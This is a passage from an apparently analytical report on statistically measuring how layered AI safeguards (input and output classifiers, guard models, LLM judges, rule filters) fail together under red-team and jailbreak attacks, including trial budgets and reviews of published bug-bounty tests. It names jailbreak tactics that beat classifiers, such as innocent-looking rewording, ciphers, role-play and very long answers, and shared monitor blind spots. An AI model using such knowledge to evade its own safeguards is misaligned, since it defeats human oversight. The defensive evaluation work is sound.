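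Missed failures are harder to notice. If the grader independently misses 30% of each safeguard's failures, the estimated ratio is still correct, but the estimated joint failure rate is about half the true rate. If it misses the same 30% of harmful answers for both safeguards, the estimated joint failure rate is 30% too low and the ratio is about 43% too high (all calculated).

Having the same model grade each answer several times helps only with random mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments by a language model. Five judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones (calculated). The correlation has to be estimated separately for correct and incorrect answers, because otherwise a grader that reliably accepts good answers and rejects bad ones would seem to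 have highly correlated errors.

The most useful check is for people to review every joint failure, which is feasible because there are so few. In the example with mislabelled prompts, reviewing 110 trials would remove the false excess. This check can only lower the count, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the trials in which at least one safeguard seemed to hold, to estimate how many joint failures the grader missed.

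### Seven safeguards compared with none

Alotaibi and Ahmed encountered all of these problems when they tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. The safeguards were two statistical filters on the prompt's text, two classifiers that read the target model's internal activations, a separate guard model, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard separately, and the researchers ran the whole test three times. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model that is fairly easy to attack. They then repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily.

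An earlier version of the study, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), reported phi coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75 for the 15 measurable pairs of safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that this version let attacks on different safeguards use the same sequence of random numbers. If neither of two safeguards affects the attack, it then produces the same prompts against both, and their failures coincide because of the test setup. The current version uses separate random numbers for every attack, and its figures replace the earlier ones.

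The study distinguishes three quantities:

| Quantity | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Overlap between behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately, then compare which harmful requests got through |
| Overlap between prompts | Show the same final prompts to every safeguard |
| Failure rate of the stack | Attack all the safeguards together |

Only the overlap between prompts corresponds to the two-by-two table.

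Alotaibi and Ahmed included a baseline for the overlap between behaviours, which most studies lack. They attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard and calculated phi between each pair of runs, treating each run as a safeguard. The three values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Because there was no safeguard, this correlation must come from the requests, the attack and the grader.

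Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These values aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because no pair was distinguishable from the baseline of two attacks on an unprotected model. The highest value was only 0.026 above the baseline, while the baseline's own highest and lowest values differed by 0.094. In the six pairs that included the guard model, phi ranged from 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because the guard model stopped nearly every attack, which left little variation to correlate.

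Shared difficulty explains most of the overlap. Phi averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs. The average fell by 71%, to 0.171, when Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Difficulty accounted for 83% of the overlap in a second analysis, which fitted a model where difficulty is the only thing the safeguards share. The safeguards were clearly not independent, but the researchers could not attribute their dependence to similar mechanisms.

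The baseline of 0.620 is also the within-cluster correlation for repeated attacks on the same request. Three attacks on each of 100 requests have a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.62, or 2.24, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 134 independent ones (calculated). Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts against the unprotected model, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%. They computed that interval as if the 300 attempts were independent. Allowing for the clustering widens it to roughly 67% to 81% (calculated).

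Alotaibi and Ahmed also showed all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts from the earlier attacks. Phi reached 1.000 for one pair, a text filter and an activation classifier, because neither blocked any of the prompts. The target model gave the same answers as it would have with no safeguard, so the two safeguards failed on the same prompts. Four of the seven behaved almost exactly like no safeguard at all, and Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the unprotected model in the comparison. They ran this part of the study only once, so it has no baseline from repeated runs.

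Attacking the safeguards together produced more failures than expected from the separate tests. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards let through 57% of attempts, while only 47% of requests had got past all six in the separate tests. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards together and found gaps of 7 to 9 percentage points, which they attribute to interactions between safeguards.

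Randomness in the attack may explain much of the gap for the pairs. If two separate attacks on the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time with a phi of 0.62, both succeed on about 67% of requests (calculated). That is 7 points below the rate for a single attack, even though there are no safeguards to interact. Comparing separate attacks counts a request as blocked if either attack happens to fail, even if a single attack on the pair would have succeeded.

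The grader added more noise. When it judged identical text twice, its score changed 17.6% of the time, and its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the majority of five judgments and always gave identical answers the same label. One of them also labelled 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader. If those labels are correct, the grader found 69% of the successful attacks, and 85% of the attacks it labelled successful were successful. Using the human labels lowered the baseline to 0.594, but still no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

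Attacks succeed three quarters of the time, so a 4.7% disagreement rate hardly affects the main result. The same rate could make estimates useless for safeguards that fail on 1% of trials. If each judgment independently had a 2.4% chance of being wrong, two judgments would disagree 4.7% of the time, and false failures would outnumber real ones by more than two to one (calculated). The grader may make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, but an evaluator would have to check that.

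The results also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts by the first automated attack, but 19% of attempts by a second one that tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The baseline phi fell to 0.296 under the second attack, and again no pair was clearly above it.

The comparison was inconclusive on Llama-2. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few requests whose outcomes changed between runs had a large effect on phi. The three baseline values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, and phi for every pair of safeguards fell within that range. The first two runs alone would have seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, because they gave a baseline of 0.504 and no pair exceeded it. The third run showed that the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion. Difficulty also explained less of the overlap than on Vicuna,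 34% instead of 71%.

The full stack of seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts on Llama-2. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the stack's failure rate would be 1.0%. Counting only the 100 different requests raises the limit to 2.95%. Both limits are calculated and apply only to this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works where safeguards are weak but yields little information where they are strong.

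## Whether dependence measured at high failure rates holds at low ones

Measuring dependence takes fewer trials when safeguards are weak, but developers need to know how dependent failures are when safeguards are strong. Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison on Llama-2, the harder of their two targets, was inconclusive largely because few attacks succeeded. If the dependence found in a stress test also held in ordinary use, a few hundred trials could replace tens of thousands.

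Designers of stress tests have some reason to expect dependence measured at high failure rates to hold at low ones. Two judges built on similar language models probably misread the same kinds of input because they learned from similar data, and sending them harder prompts or loosening their cut-offs doesn't change what they learned. Critics reply that the failures that remain when safeguards work well may be different. Many failures under stress are errors that one safeguard makes independently of the other and that a better safeguard would avoid. Removing those could leave mostly failures that both safeguards share, which would make dependence higher. Dependence could also be lower in ordinary use, if the stress test used prompts that are hard for any safeguard.

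### Five extrapolations from one table

Suppose that under stress each safeguard fails on 10% of trials and both fail on 3%, three times as many as independence predicts. In ordinary use, each fails on 0.1%. To predict how often both fail then, the evaluator has to assume that some measure of dependence stays the same. The choice has a very large effect (calculated):

| Measure assumed constant | Value under stress | Observed-to-expected ratio at 1% | Ratio at 0.1% | Joint failure rate at 0.1% |
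|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0003% |
| Odds ratio | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.0005% |
| Correlation between hidden normal scores | 0.46 | 11 | 43 | 0.0043% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.22 | 23 | 223 | 0.022% |
| Conditional failure rate | 30% | 30 | 300 | 0.030% |

The pair lets through about one attack in 200,000 if the odds ratio is constant, but one in 23,000 if the correlation between hidden scores is constant.

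Running more trials under stress can't show which row is right, because all five models fit the stress-test table perfectly. A two-by-two table has only three free proportions, since the four must add up to 1, and each model has three adjustable numbers, two for the separate failure rates and one for dependence.

Engineers who test redundant sensors for automated driving have a similar choice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a binomial model that assumes the sensors' errors are independent and a beta-binomial model that allows dependence. With two sensors, the correlation in the beta-binomial model is phi, so keeping it constant would give the fourth row of the table.

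### Hidden scores and tail dependence

The third row uses Pearson's tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each input has a hidden score for each safeguard, measuring how well it evades that safeguard. In this model, a safeguard fails when the input's score for it is above a cut-off. Across inputs, the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r.

A failure rate of 10% puts each cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The evaluator then finds that both scores exceed 1.28 on 3% of inputs when r is 0.46. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the cut-offs are 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If r is still 0.46, both scores exceed them on 0.0043% of inputs.

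This model seems natural for classifiers that compute a score, because tightening a classifier means moving its cut-off. But the evaluator has data only from the part of the distribution above 1.28 and needs to know its shape above 3.09. Two distributions can agree closely above 1.28 and still differ greatly above 3.09.

Tail dependence is the limit of the conditional failure rate as both failure rates approach zero. This limit is zero for a constant odds ratio and for normal scores with any correlation below 1, but the conditional rate falls faster with a constant odds ratio. As the failure rates fall from 10% to 1% and then 0.1%, the conditional failure rate falls from 30% to 4.7% and then 0.5% with a constant odds ratio, and from 30% to 11% and then 4.3% with normal scores. If the safeguards share a blind spot, the limit may be above zero.

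Suppose that both safeguards always fail on 0.05% of inputs, perhaps those in a language neither can process. In the stress test, these inputs would raise the joint failure rate from 3% to about 3.05%, and measuring that rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 450,000 trials. In ordinary use, the same inputs would account for half of each safeguard's failures, and the observed-to-expected ratio would be at least 500 (all calculated), which no model fitted to the stress test would predict.

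### Two judges, and a judge with a rule filter

Yang provides the most detailed data on pairs like those a developer might deploy. The two judges described earlier shared 29 of their 59 misses each, while the rule filter missed 75 of the 560 actions and shared 7 of those misses with one of the judges. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

- two judges: 29 × 471/(30 × 30) = 15.2
- rule filter and judge: 7 × 433/(68 × 52) = 0.86

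The two judges are clearly dependent, but how much this increases joint misses at lower failure rates depends on the statistical model. If each judge improved until it missed 0.1% of actions, a constant odds ratio would give about 15 times as many joint misses as independence predicts, while a constant correlation between normal scores would give about 180 times as many (calculated).

For the rule filter, Yang tried to show independence with an equivalence test. A pair would pass if the exact 90% interval for its odds ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed:

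| Judge paired with the rule filter | Joint misses | Odds ratio | Exact 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2.19 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 1.19 | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Claude Opus | 7 | 0.86 | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.35 |

Three of the four pairs could not have passed the test, because even an odds ratio of exactly 1 would have given an interval wider than the permitted range. The Sonnet pair had enough data to pass, but its interval extended below 0.5, and an odds ratio that low would mean that the safeguards fail together less often than expected by chance. Yang concludes that the test detected no dependence but did not establish independence.

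A developer concerned only with safety could use a one-sided test, which is a little more lenient. The upper limits on the odds ratio for the Opus and Sonnet pairs are below 2, so both would have passed, before any correction for testing four pairs. That result would still apply only to miss rates of 10% to 17%. If the odds ratio for the Opus pair were at its upper limit of 1.79, the excess at a miss rate of 0.1% would be about 1.8-fold with a constant odds ratio and about fivefold with normal scores (calculated).

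### Counting an escalation as a catch or a miss

All of these figures count an escalation to a human reviewer as a catch. An escalation doesn't stop anything if nobody reviews it, so Yang repeated the analysis counting escalations as misses. This reversed five conclusions, mostly because GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions, while the other judges each escalated between 2 and 17.

When escalations no longer counted as catches, GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, taking it from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. Its phi with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33. When added to the other three judges, it had seemed to catch 21 actions that they all missed, but 8 of those were escalations. Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different vendor was halved. The fifth reversal was that all 12 comparisons between stacks with and without the rule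 filter became statistically significant, up from 6. In every case, counting escalations as catches had favoured the judge that escalated most.

Counting escalations as misses also affected the equivalence test. The interval for the Sonnet pair became 0.51 to 1.59, which is inside the permitted range, but the pair still failed the test after correction for multiple tests.

The two scoring rules also allow a rough check of the extrapolation models, because GPT-5.5's failure rate differs between them. It missed 55 actions under the stricter rule and 8 under the other, while the Opus judge missed 61 and 59. The two judges shared 27 misses under the stricter rule, which gives an odds ratio of 13.4 and a hidden-score correlation of 0.69. Under the other rule, they shared 6 misses, compared with 4.7 predicted by a constant odds ratio and 6.0 by a constant correlation. This check rules out a constant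 phi, which would require 9 joint misses when GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions (all calculated).

This is weak evidence for the normal model, since a difference of one or two joint misses could easily be chance. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, the odds ratio barely changed between the two rules, from 8.0 to 8.6 (calculated).

### The same safeguards on other inputs

The 560 actions come from three collections that differ a lot in difficulty. The rule filter's developers had used two of the collections to improve it, and it missed about 6% of the actions in those two. It missed 53% of the 87 actions in the third, which is mostly about cloud services and infrastructure.

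Pooling the collections made the rule filter's misses look more independent of the other safeguards' misses than they were within each collection. Of the filter's 75 misses, 46 were in the cloud collection, where the Opus judge missed only one action (calculated), so the two safeguards seemed to compensate for each other's weaknesses. When Yang combined the odds ratios from within each collection, this pair's odds ratio was 2.18, compared with 0.86 in the pooled data. The combined ratios for the four pairs that include the rule filter ranged from 1.7 to 4.0. None differs significantly from 1, but they are less reassuring than the pooled figures.

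Adding rules for cloud services reduced the filter's misses on the cloud collection from 46 to 29, but all four judges had already caught the 17 actions that the new rules caught. The filter and the Haiku judge still had 2 joint misses, so their odds ratio rose from 0.9 to 2.1 (calculated). Two joint misses are too few to estimate dependence reliably, but this is the process the critics describe, in which an improvement removes the failures that were not shared.

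The safeguards did much worse on an outside set of risky command-line scripts called RedCode-Exec. Among the 558 scripts that all the judges assessed, the rule filter missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407, counting escalations as misses. To compare such different conditions, Yang calculates how many independent safeguards would give the observed joint miss rate:

equivalent number of safeguards = ln(joint miss rate)/ln(g)

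Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two independent safeguards count as 2, and two that overlap completely count as 1 if their miss rates are equal, or somewhat more if they are not. Yang rescales this count so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. On the original 560 actions, the rule-filter pairs scored 0.86 to 1.10 and the pairs of judges 0.08 to 0.33. On the outside set, the rule-filter pairs fell to 0.43 to 0.49, and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19.

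The odds ratios for the rule-filter pairs rose from about 1 to between 5 and 11 (calculated from the published ranges). An evaluator who had used RedCode-Exec as a stress test would have concluded that the rule filter and the judges were strongly dependent, which was not true for the original actions. Shared difficulty explains much of the change. After Yang grouped the scripts by how many other safeguards missed them, two of the three rule-filter pairs showed no detectable dependence.

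The ranking of pairs by dependence was more stable than the amount of dependence. Rule-filter pairs were less dependent than judge pairs in every collection, although the intervals overlapped within each collection. The ranking also held when Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet. That judge's misses fell from 107 to 31, but phi for the judge pairs ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 before. A stress test may therefore be good enough for choosing between a rule filter and a second judge, even if we can't use it to predict how often the chosen pair will fail together.

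### What happened as programs became more reliable

The largest body of evidence on falling failure rates comes from ordinary software. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) uses more than 2.5 million programs that people submitted to a programming website, written to over 1,500 specifications. A test harness ran the programs for each problem on the same inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000. To lower the average failure rate, van der Meulen removed the least reliable programs from the pool step by step, and at each step calculated how much a randomly chosen pair improved on a single program.

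Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but failures became more correlated as programs became more reliable. For reliable programs, adding a second program reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold on average. If each program fails once in 10,000 inputs, independence would give a ten-thousandfold reduction, so a hundredfold reduction means that joint failures are 100 times as common as independence predicts (calculated).

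This is the strongest evidence against relying on stress tests. The unreliable programs showed almost no dependence, so anyone extrapolating from them with either a constant odds ratio or a constant hidden-score correlation would have predicted almost none among the reliable programs.

One weakness of the comparison is that it doesn't follow any single pair of programs as they improve. The reliable pool contains different programs from the unreliable one, and perhaps few of them are faulty. For one problem, 5,901 of 11,519 programs in C and C++ failed on more than 10% of inputs, 5,368 never failed, and only 250 were in between. Van der Meulen also found that a few common bugs largely determine which inputs are difficult, so pairs of nearly correct programs may simply share a bug.

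In the thesis, run-time checks, which flag a program's output if it looks implausible, were as effective for reliable programs as for unreliable ones. This suggests that results measured at high failure rates may carry over to low ones better for a simple check that works differently from the main safeguard. However, the checks caught far fewer failures than a second program did, and how many they caught varied widely from problem to problem.

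### Redundant perception networks

Developers of automated vehicles also hope to multiply together the failure rates of redundant systems. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports experiments on pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. The researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them.

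Even for networks with different training data and architectures, phi was about 1.0 on the images with the most certain predictions. It fell steadily to 0.27 for the letters and 0.23 for the photographs with the most uncertain predictions. A stress test using only the hardest images would therefore have greatly understated phi on the easy ones, where errors are presumably rarest.

The sorting probably exaggerates this pattern. When both networks make high-confidence predictions for an image, they usually agree, so both are right or both are wrong. Mislabelled images would also exaggerate the pattern, as mislabelled prompts do for safeguards.

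Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how much data it takes to show that phi is low enough to ignore. By their formula, showing that phi is no larger than the failure rate takes about 3.8 million trials for two networks that each fail on 0.1% of inputs. They conclude that showing correlation is low takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which is why a valid extrapolation would be useful.

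Giving the networks different inputs reduced dependence much more than changing their design. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average phi was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw the same image of a letter. The networks also made more errors on the digits (about 25% instead of 9%), but the higher error rate doesn't account for the lower phi, because the odds ratio also fell, from about 76 to about 3 (calculated from the averages).

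Real sensors are more varied, but the type of fault still matters. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption for an isolated environmental problem, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps working. The assumption does not hold for software faults that corrupt or delay the data before the system combines them, or for calibration faults that shift measurements while each sensor still looks healthy. A test in bad weather would produce many environmental failures and could miss the software and calibration faults entirely.

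### Errors that language models share

Recent studies of language models mostly agree that better models make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

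Among the 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair (calculated from the regression), while having the same developer added only 2 points. This fits the critics' view that rarer errors are more alike. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would all choose the same correct option and be marked wrong.

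The measure is based on whether two models' answers match on questions both got wrong. It doesn't translate directly to safeguards, because a safeguard can fail in only one way, by letting the input through. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer out of all the cases where at least one is wrong. It compares this with a baseline that accounts for each pair's error rates. The baseline is essential when error rates differ, because even independent safeguards share a larger fraction of their failures when they fail often.

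Voting among models is also a poor guide to stacking them, because a stack of safeguards needs only one to hold. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the relevant figure for a stack and is higher than the best single model's score. The failures were still strongly dependent, since all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If the models were independent, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 14 million, even if each were wrong on a third of them (calculated).

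Some of this correlation persists when the test changes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three language models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after excluding those whose answers the models might have seen in training. Part of this correlation presumably comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted. The comparison also changed the questions without deliberately changing how often the models fail, so it only partly supports the stress tester.

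### Measuring one pair at several failure rates

None of these studies measured the same pair of safeguards at both a high and a low failure rate with enough joint failures at each. An evaluator could do this by saving both safeguards' scores on one random sample of harmful inputs and choosing cut-offs that give failure rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The inputs should stay the same because a different mix of prompts changes the dependence by itself. The evaluator would fit each model to the results at 10% and write down its predictions for the lower rates before counting the joint failures there.

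In the example with a threefold excess at 10%, choosing between a constant odds ratio and normal scores takes fewer trials than measuring the dependence precisely:

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Trials | Joint failures expected with a constant odds ratio | Joint failures expected with normal scores | Choose normal scores if there are at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
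| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3 |

At a 1% failure rate, this rule picks the wrong model about 3% of the time if the odds ratio is constant and 7% of the time if the normal model is right. At 0.1%, the error rates are about 4% and 5%, respectively. These calculated figures assume that the dependence at a 10% failure rate is known. In practice, 10,000 trials at that rate would determine the odds ratio to within a factor of about 1.2.

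A count well above both models' predictions at 0.1% would suggest that there is a type of input both safeguards miss. The evaluator could then look for what the inputs that defeated both safeguards have in common. If the counts matched one model, that would justify using the model for this pair of safeguards and this way of changing the failure rate. The model would need to be tested again if a safeguard failed less often for another reason, such as retraining or easier attacks.

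## How many red-team trials two AI safeguards would take

Dependence measured on weakened safeguards may not hold for strong ones, so an evaluator has to budget for trials at the failure rates the safeguards will have in use. The number of trials depends first on what the developer wants to decide. To find out whether two safeguards share a serious blind spot, the evaluator needs to detect a large excess of joint failures. Predicting how often the safeguards will fail together on a new mix of attacks requires measuring the dependence. If the developer wants to justify multiplying their failure rates, the evaluator has to show that the dependence is small.

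### Budgets by failure rate and aim

The table gives the number of independent trials for two safeguards that fail equally often (calculated):

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Detect a large excess | Measure the odds ratio to within a factor of 2 | Show the odds ratio is below 2 | Show the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 82,000 | 130,000 | 180,000 |
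| 0.1% | 300,000 | 8 million | 13 million | 18 million |

A large excess means ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts. The first row uses three times as many, because at a 10% failure rate a tenfold excess would mean the two safeguards always fail together.

The last column is for an equivalence test with 80% power, and its formula is

trials ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)²/(ln 2)² ÷ (p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

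The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a pair at either limit. The 1.282 corresponds to a 20% chance of wrongly failing an independent pair, split between the two limits. The numerator is 17.8, roughly the number of joint failures the test needs when failures are rare. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, which lowers the 1.282 to 0.842.

Both equivalence columns assume that the safeguards are independent. The whole table also assumes that the evaluator guessed each safeguard's failure rate correctly, sampled attacks independently from the distribution expected in use, and labelled every outcome correctly.

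The detection figures come from Poisson probabilities, but the other columns rely on Woolf's approximation. For the equivalence test at 1%, we can check that approximation against the exact conditional interval. Two independent safeguards would produce an average of about 18 joint failures in 180,000 trials. They would pass the test with 15 to 25 joint failures, which happens about 75% of the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 210,000 trials (calculated).

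If a red team writes five variants of each attack idea and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2 and every figure in the table doubles. The equivalence test at 1% then needs 360,000 trials from 72,000 different ideas. For detection, doubling is only a rough guide, because two joint failures are enough to declare an excess under the rule at 1%, and both could come from variants of one idea. The evaluator should count only joint failures from different ideas.

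### Three pairs of safeguards

The first pair has the miss rates of Yang's rule filter and one of the judges, 13.4% and 10.5%. Showing that their odds ratio is within a factor of 2 takes about 1,600 independent cases by the formula and about 1,800 with the exact interval. Yang's 560 cases were enough to detect an odds ratio of about 2.5 with 80% power, but far too few to establish independence (all calculated). A test three times as large is quite feasible with written-out actions that no one has to adapt to the safeguards.

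If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, it takes about 3,000 trials to detect a tenfold excess of joint failures and about 180,000 to support the equivalence claim. If the second safeguard is slow or expensive, the evaluator can run it only on the prompts that get past the first, plus four times as many that the first blocks. The equivalence test then takes about 225,000 screened prompts but only about 11,000 runs of the second safeguard (calculated). Whether that is affordable depends mostly on the cost of producing varied prompts.

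At failure rates of 0.1%, the same claim takes about 18 million trials, and I don't expect any developer to run that many. Even if one did, labelling errors would ruin the test. Independent safeguards would fail together about 18 times in 18 million trials, so if one prompt in a million were harmless but labelled harmful, false joint failures would be as common as real ones (calculated). For most purposes, it is better to bound the joint failure rate directly. About 30,000 trials without a joint failure would put that rate below 0.01%, a tenth of the rate for either safeguard alone.

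### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described layered safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on a bug-bounty program in which outside testers attacked a Claude model guarded by one classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later versions of the system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company combines trained refusals with separate classifiers to guard against cyber misuse of its GPT-6 Astra model.

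| Test | Size | Published failures | Outcomes for each safeguard on the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, bug bounty | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | 0.5% of sampled attempts beat both classifiers | Input classifier and full system only |
| Cunningham and colleagues, red-teaming of four systems | 198,000 to 695,000 queries per system | 1 to 13 serious vulnerabilities per system | Whole system only |
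| Cunningham and colleagues, saved attacks | About 7,000 exchanges | About 1.4% for the best internal classifier | Yes, summarized as correlations between scores |
| OpenAI, cyber jailbreaks | Not stated | 8.5% of requests not refused | Model only |

The bug-bounty program provides most of the data needed to estimate how two deployed classifiers fail together. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries against several configurations. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier. To judge dependence, we would also need the output classifier's failure rate on all the attacks that succeed without any classifier. Based on the published figures, that rate could be anywhere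 from 3.6% to 89%, so the observed-to-expected ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 7 (calculated). Replaying the same prompts with only the output classifier switched on would measure this rate.

In the same experiment, the number of queries overstates the number of trials. Even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of the sampled queries, probably because testers had changed the questions to get past the classifiers. The other 84% were not trials in the sense used here. Counting them as successful blocks by both safeguards would inflate the observed-to-expected ratio about sixfold (calculated), because they add to the total without adding any failures.

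The later red-teaming was larger. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and one in 198,000 against the newest system. Even if every query were an independent trial, two equally robust systems would show a difference at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time (calculated). The tests record only whether an attack beat the whole system, so they can't show how two safeguards fail together.

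If 16% of the 198,000 queries were real trials, there were about 32,000 trials. With both classifiers' outcomes for each trial and failure rates of 1%, a threefold excess of joint failures could have been detected with 80% power. At failure rates of 0.1%, the excess would have had to be about fiftyfold. These calculations assume independent trials.

Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on the same 7,000 or so saved exchanges. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, and the others were separate language models. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a language model's scores than two language models' scores had with each other, and pairing the probe with a language model blocked more attacks than pairing two language models. This is good evidence for choosing the probe as the second classifier. But a rank correlation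 covers all the exchanges, including the great majority that both classifiers catch, and doesn't show how many both miss.

If two classifiers each miss 1.4% of 7,000 independent exchanges, we would expect about 1.4 joint misses if their misses were independent, and the test could detect a fourfold excess. With a design effect of 5.75, which would result from 20 variants per idea and a correlation of 0.25 between them, the test could detect only an excess of about twelvefold or more. Showing that the odds ratio is between 0.5 and 2 would take about 94,000 independent exchanges (all calculated).

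The newest system also arranges its classifiers differently. The probe checks every exchange and sends roughly the most suspicious 5.5% to a language-model classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block. An attack that the probe doesn't send on gets through without reaching the second classifier, so multiplying the two classifiers' failure rates would not give this system's failure rate even if their failures were independent.

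OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests leave out the production classifiers, so its figures measure only the model's own refusals. When the model refuses, there is no harmful answer for an output classifier to catch or miss, so the useful measure for this pair is the classifier's conditional failure rate. As calculated earlier, 29 successful jailbreaks, all caught by the classifier, put that rate below 10%.

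The number of attacks needed to collect 29 jailbreaks rises quickly as the model gets better at resisting them. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of requests, so collecting 29 failures would take about 340 requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 41%, so it would take about 70. In tests of instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Collecting 29 failures there would take about 14,000 attacks instead of about 770. All of these request and attack counts are calculated from the reported rates.

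### Manual and automated trials

Manual attacks could cost less than 20 cents per attempt in payouts, or about $32,000 for 180,000 attempts (calculated). This estimate combines figures from two programs. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. In the final test by Cunningham and colleagues, testers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. The real cost would be higher because the estimate excludes staff, computing and grading, and the later program offered larger rewards.

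The 114 attempts an hour can't all be separate ideas. The one serious vulnerability in that test took 30 hours to find. If a trial means a fresh campaign of that length, 1,736 hours amount to about 58 trials. An intermediate assumption is that a tester has one new idea an hour. Detecting a tenfold excess at 1% would then take 3,000 hours and $60,000, less than the 2025 program, while the equivalence test would take 180,000 hours and $3.6 million (all calculated).

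Automated attacks can produce far more prompts, but often from very few starting points. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers with 5,681 attempts that combined known jailbreak techniques, all targeting the same ten chemical-weapons questions. If outcomes for the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, those attempts would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones (calculated). The paper's error bars treat the attempts as independent.

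Attacks that adapt to a safeguard also need much more computing per trial. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack went through 30 generations of 24 candidates to find each final prompt. They could run it thousands of times, but every prompt used framing sentences from the same pool of 30, so the results cover only one style of attack.

Manual testers bring more variety, although they also converge on whatever works. The bug-bounty testers tried role-play, ciphers, text hidden in images and long conversations. The most successful reports mostly relied on rewording the question to look innocent or asking for very long answers, which scored well with the grader because they covered so much material.

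It makes sense for people to supply the attack ideas and software to produce a few variants of each. The evaluator can then replay the saved prompts against both safeguards. Live attacks alone won't fill the two-by-two table, because a stack of safeguards usually stops checking a prompt once one of them blocks it.

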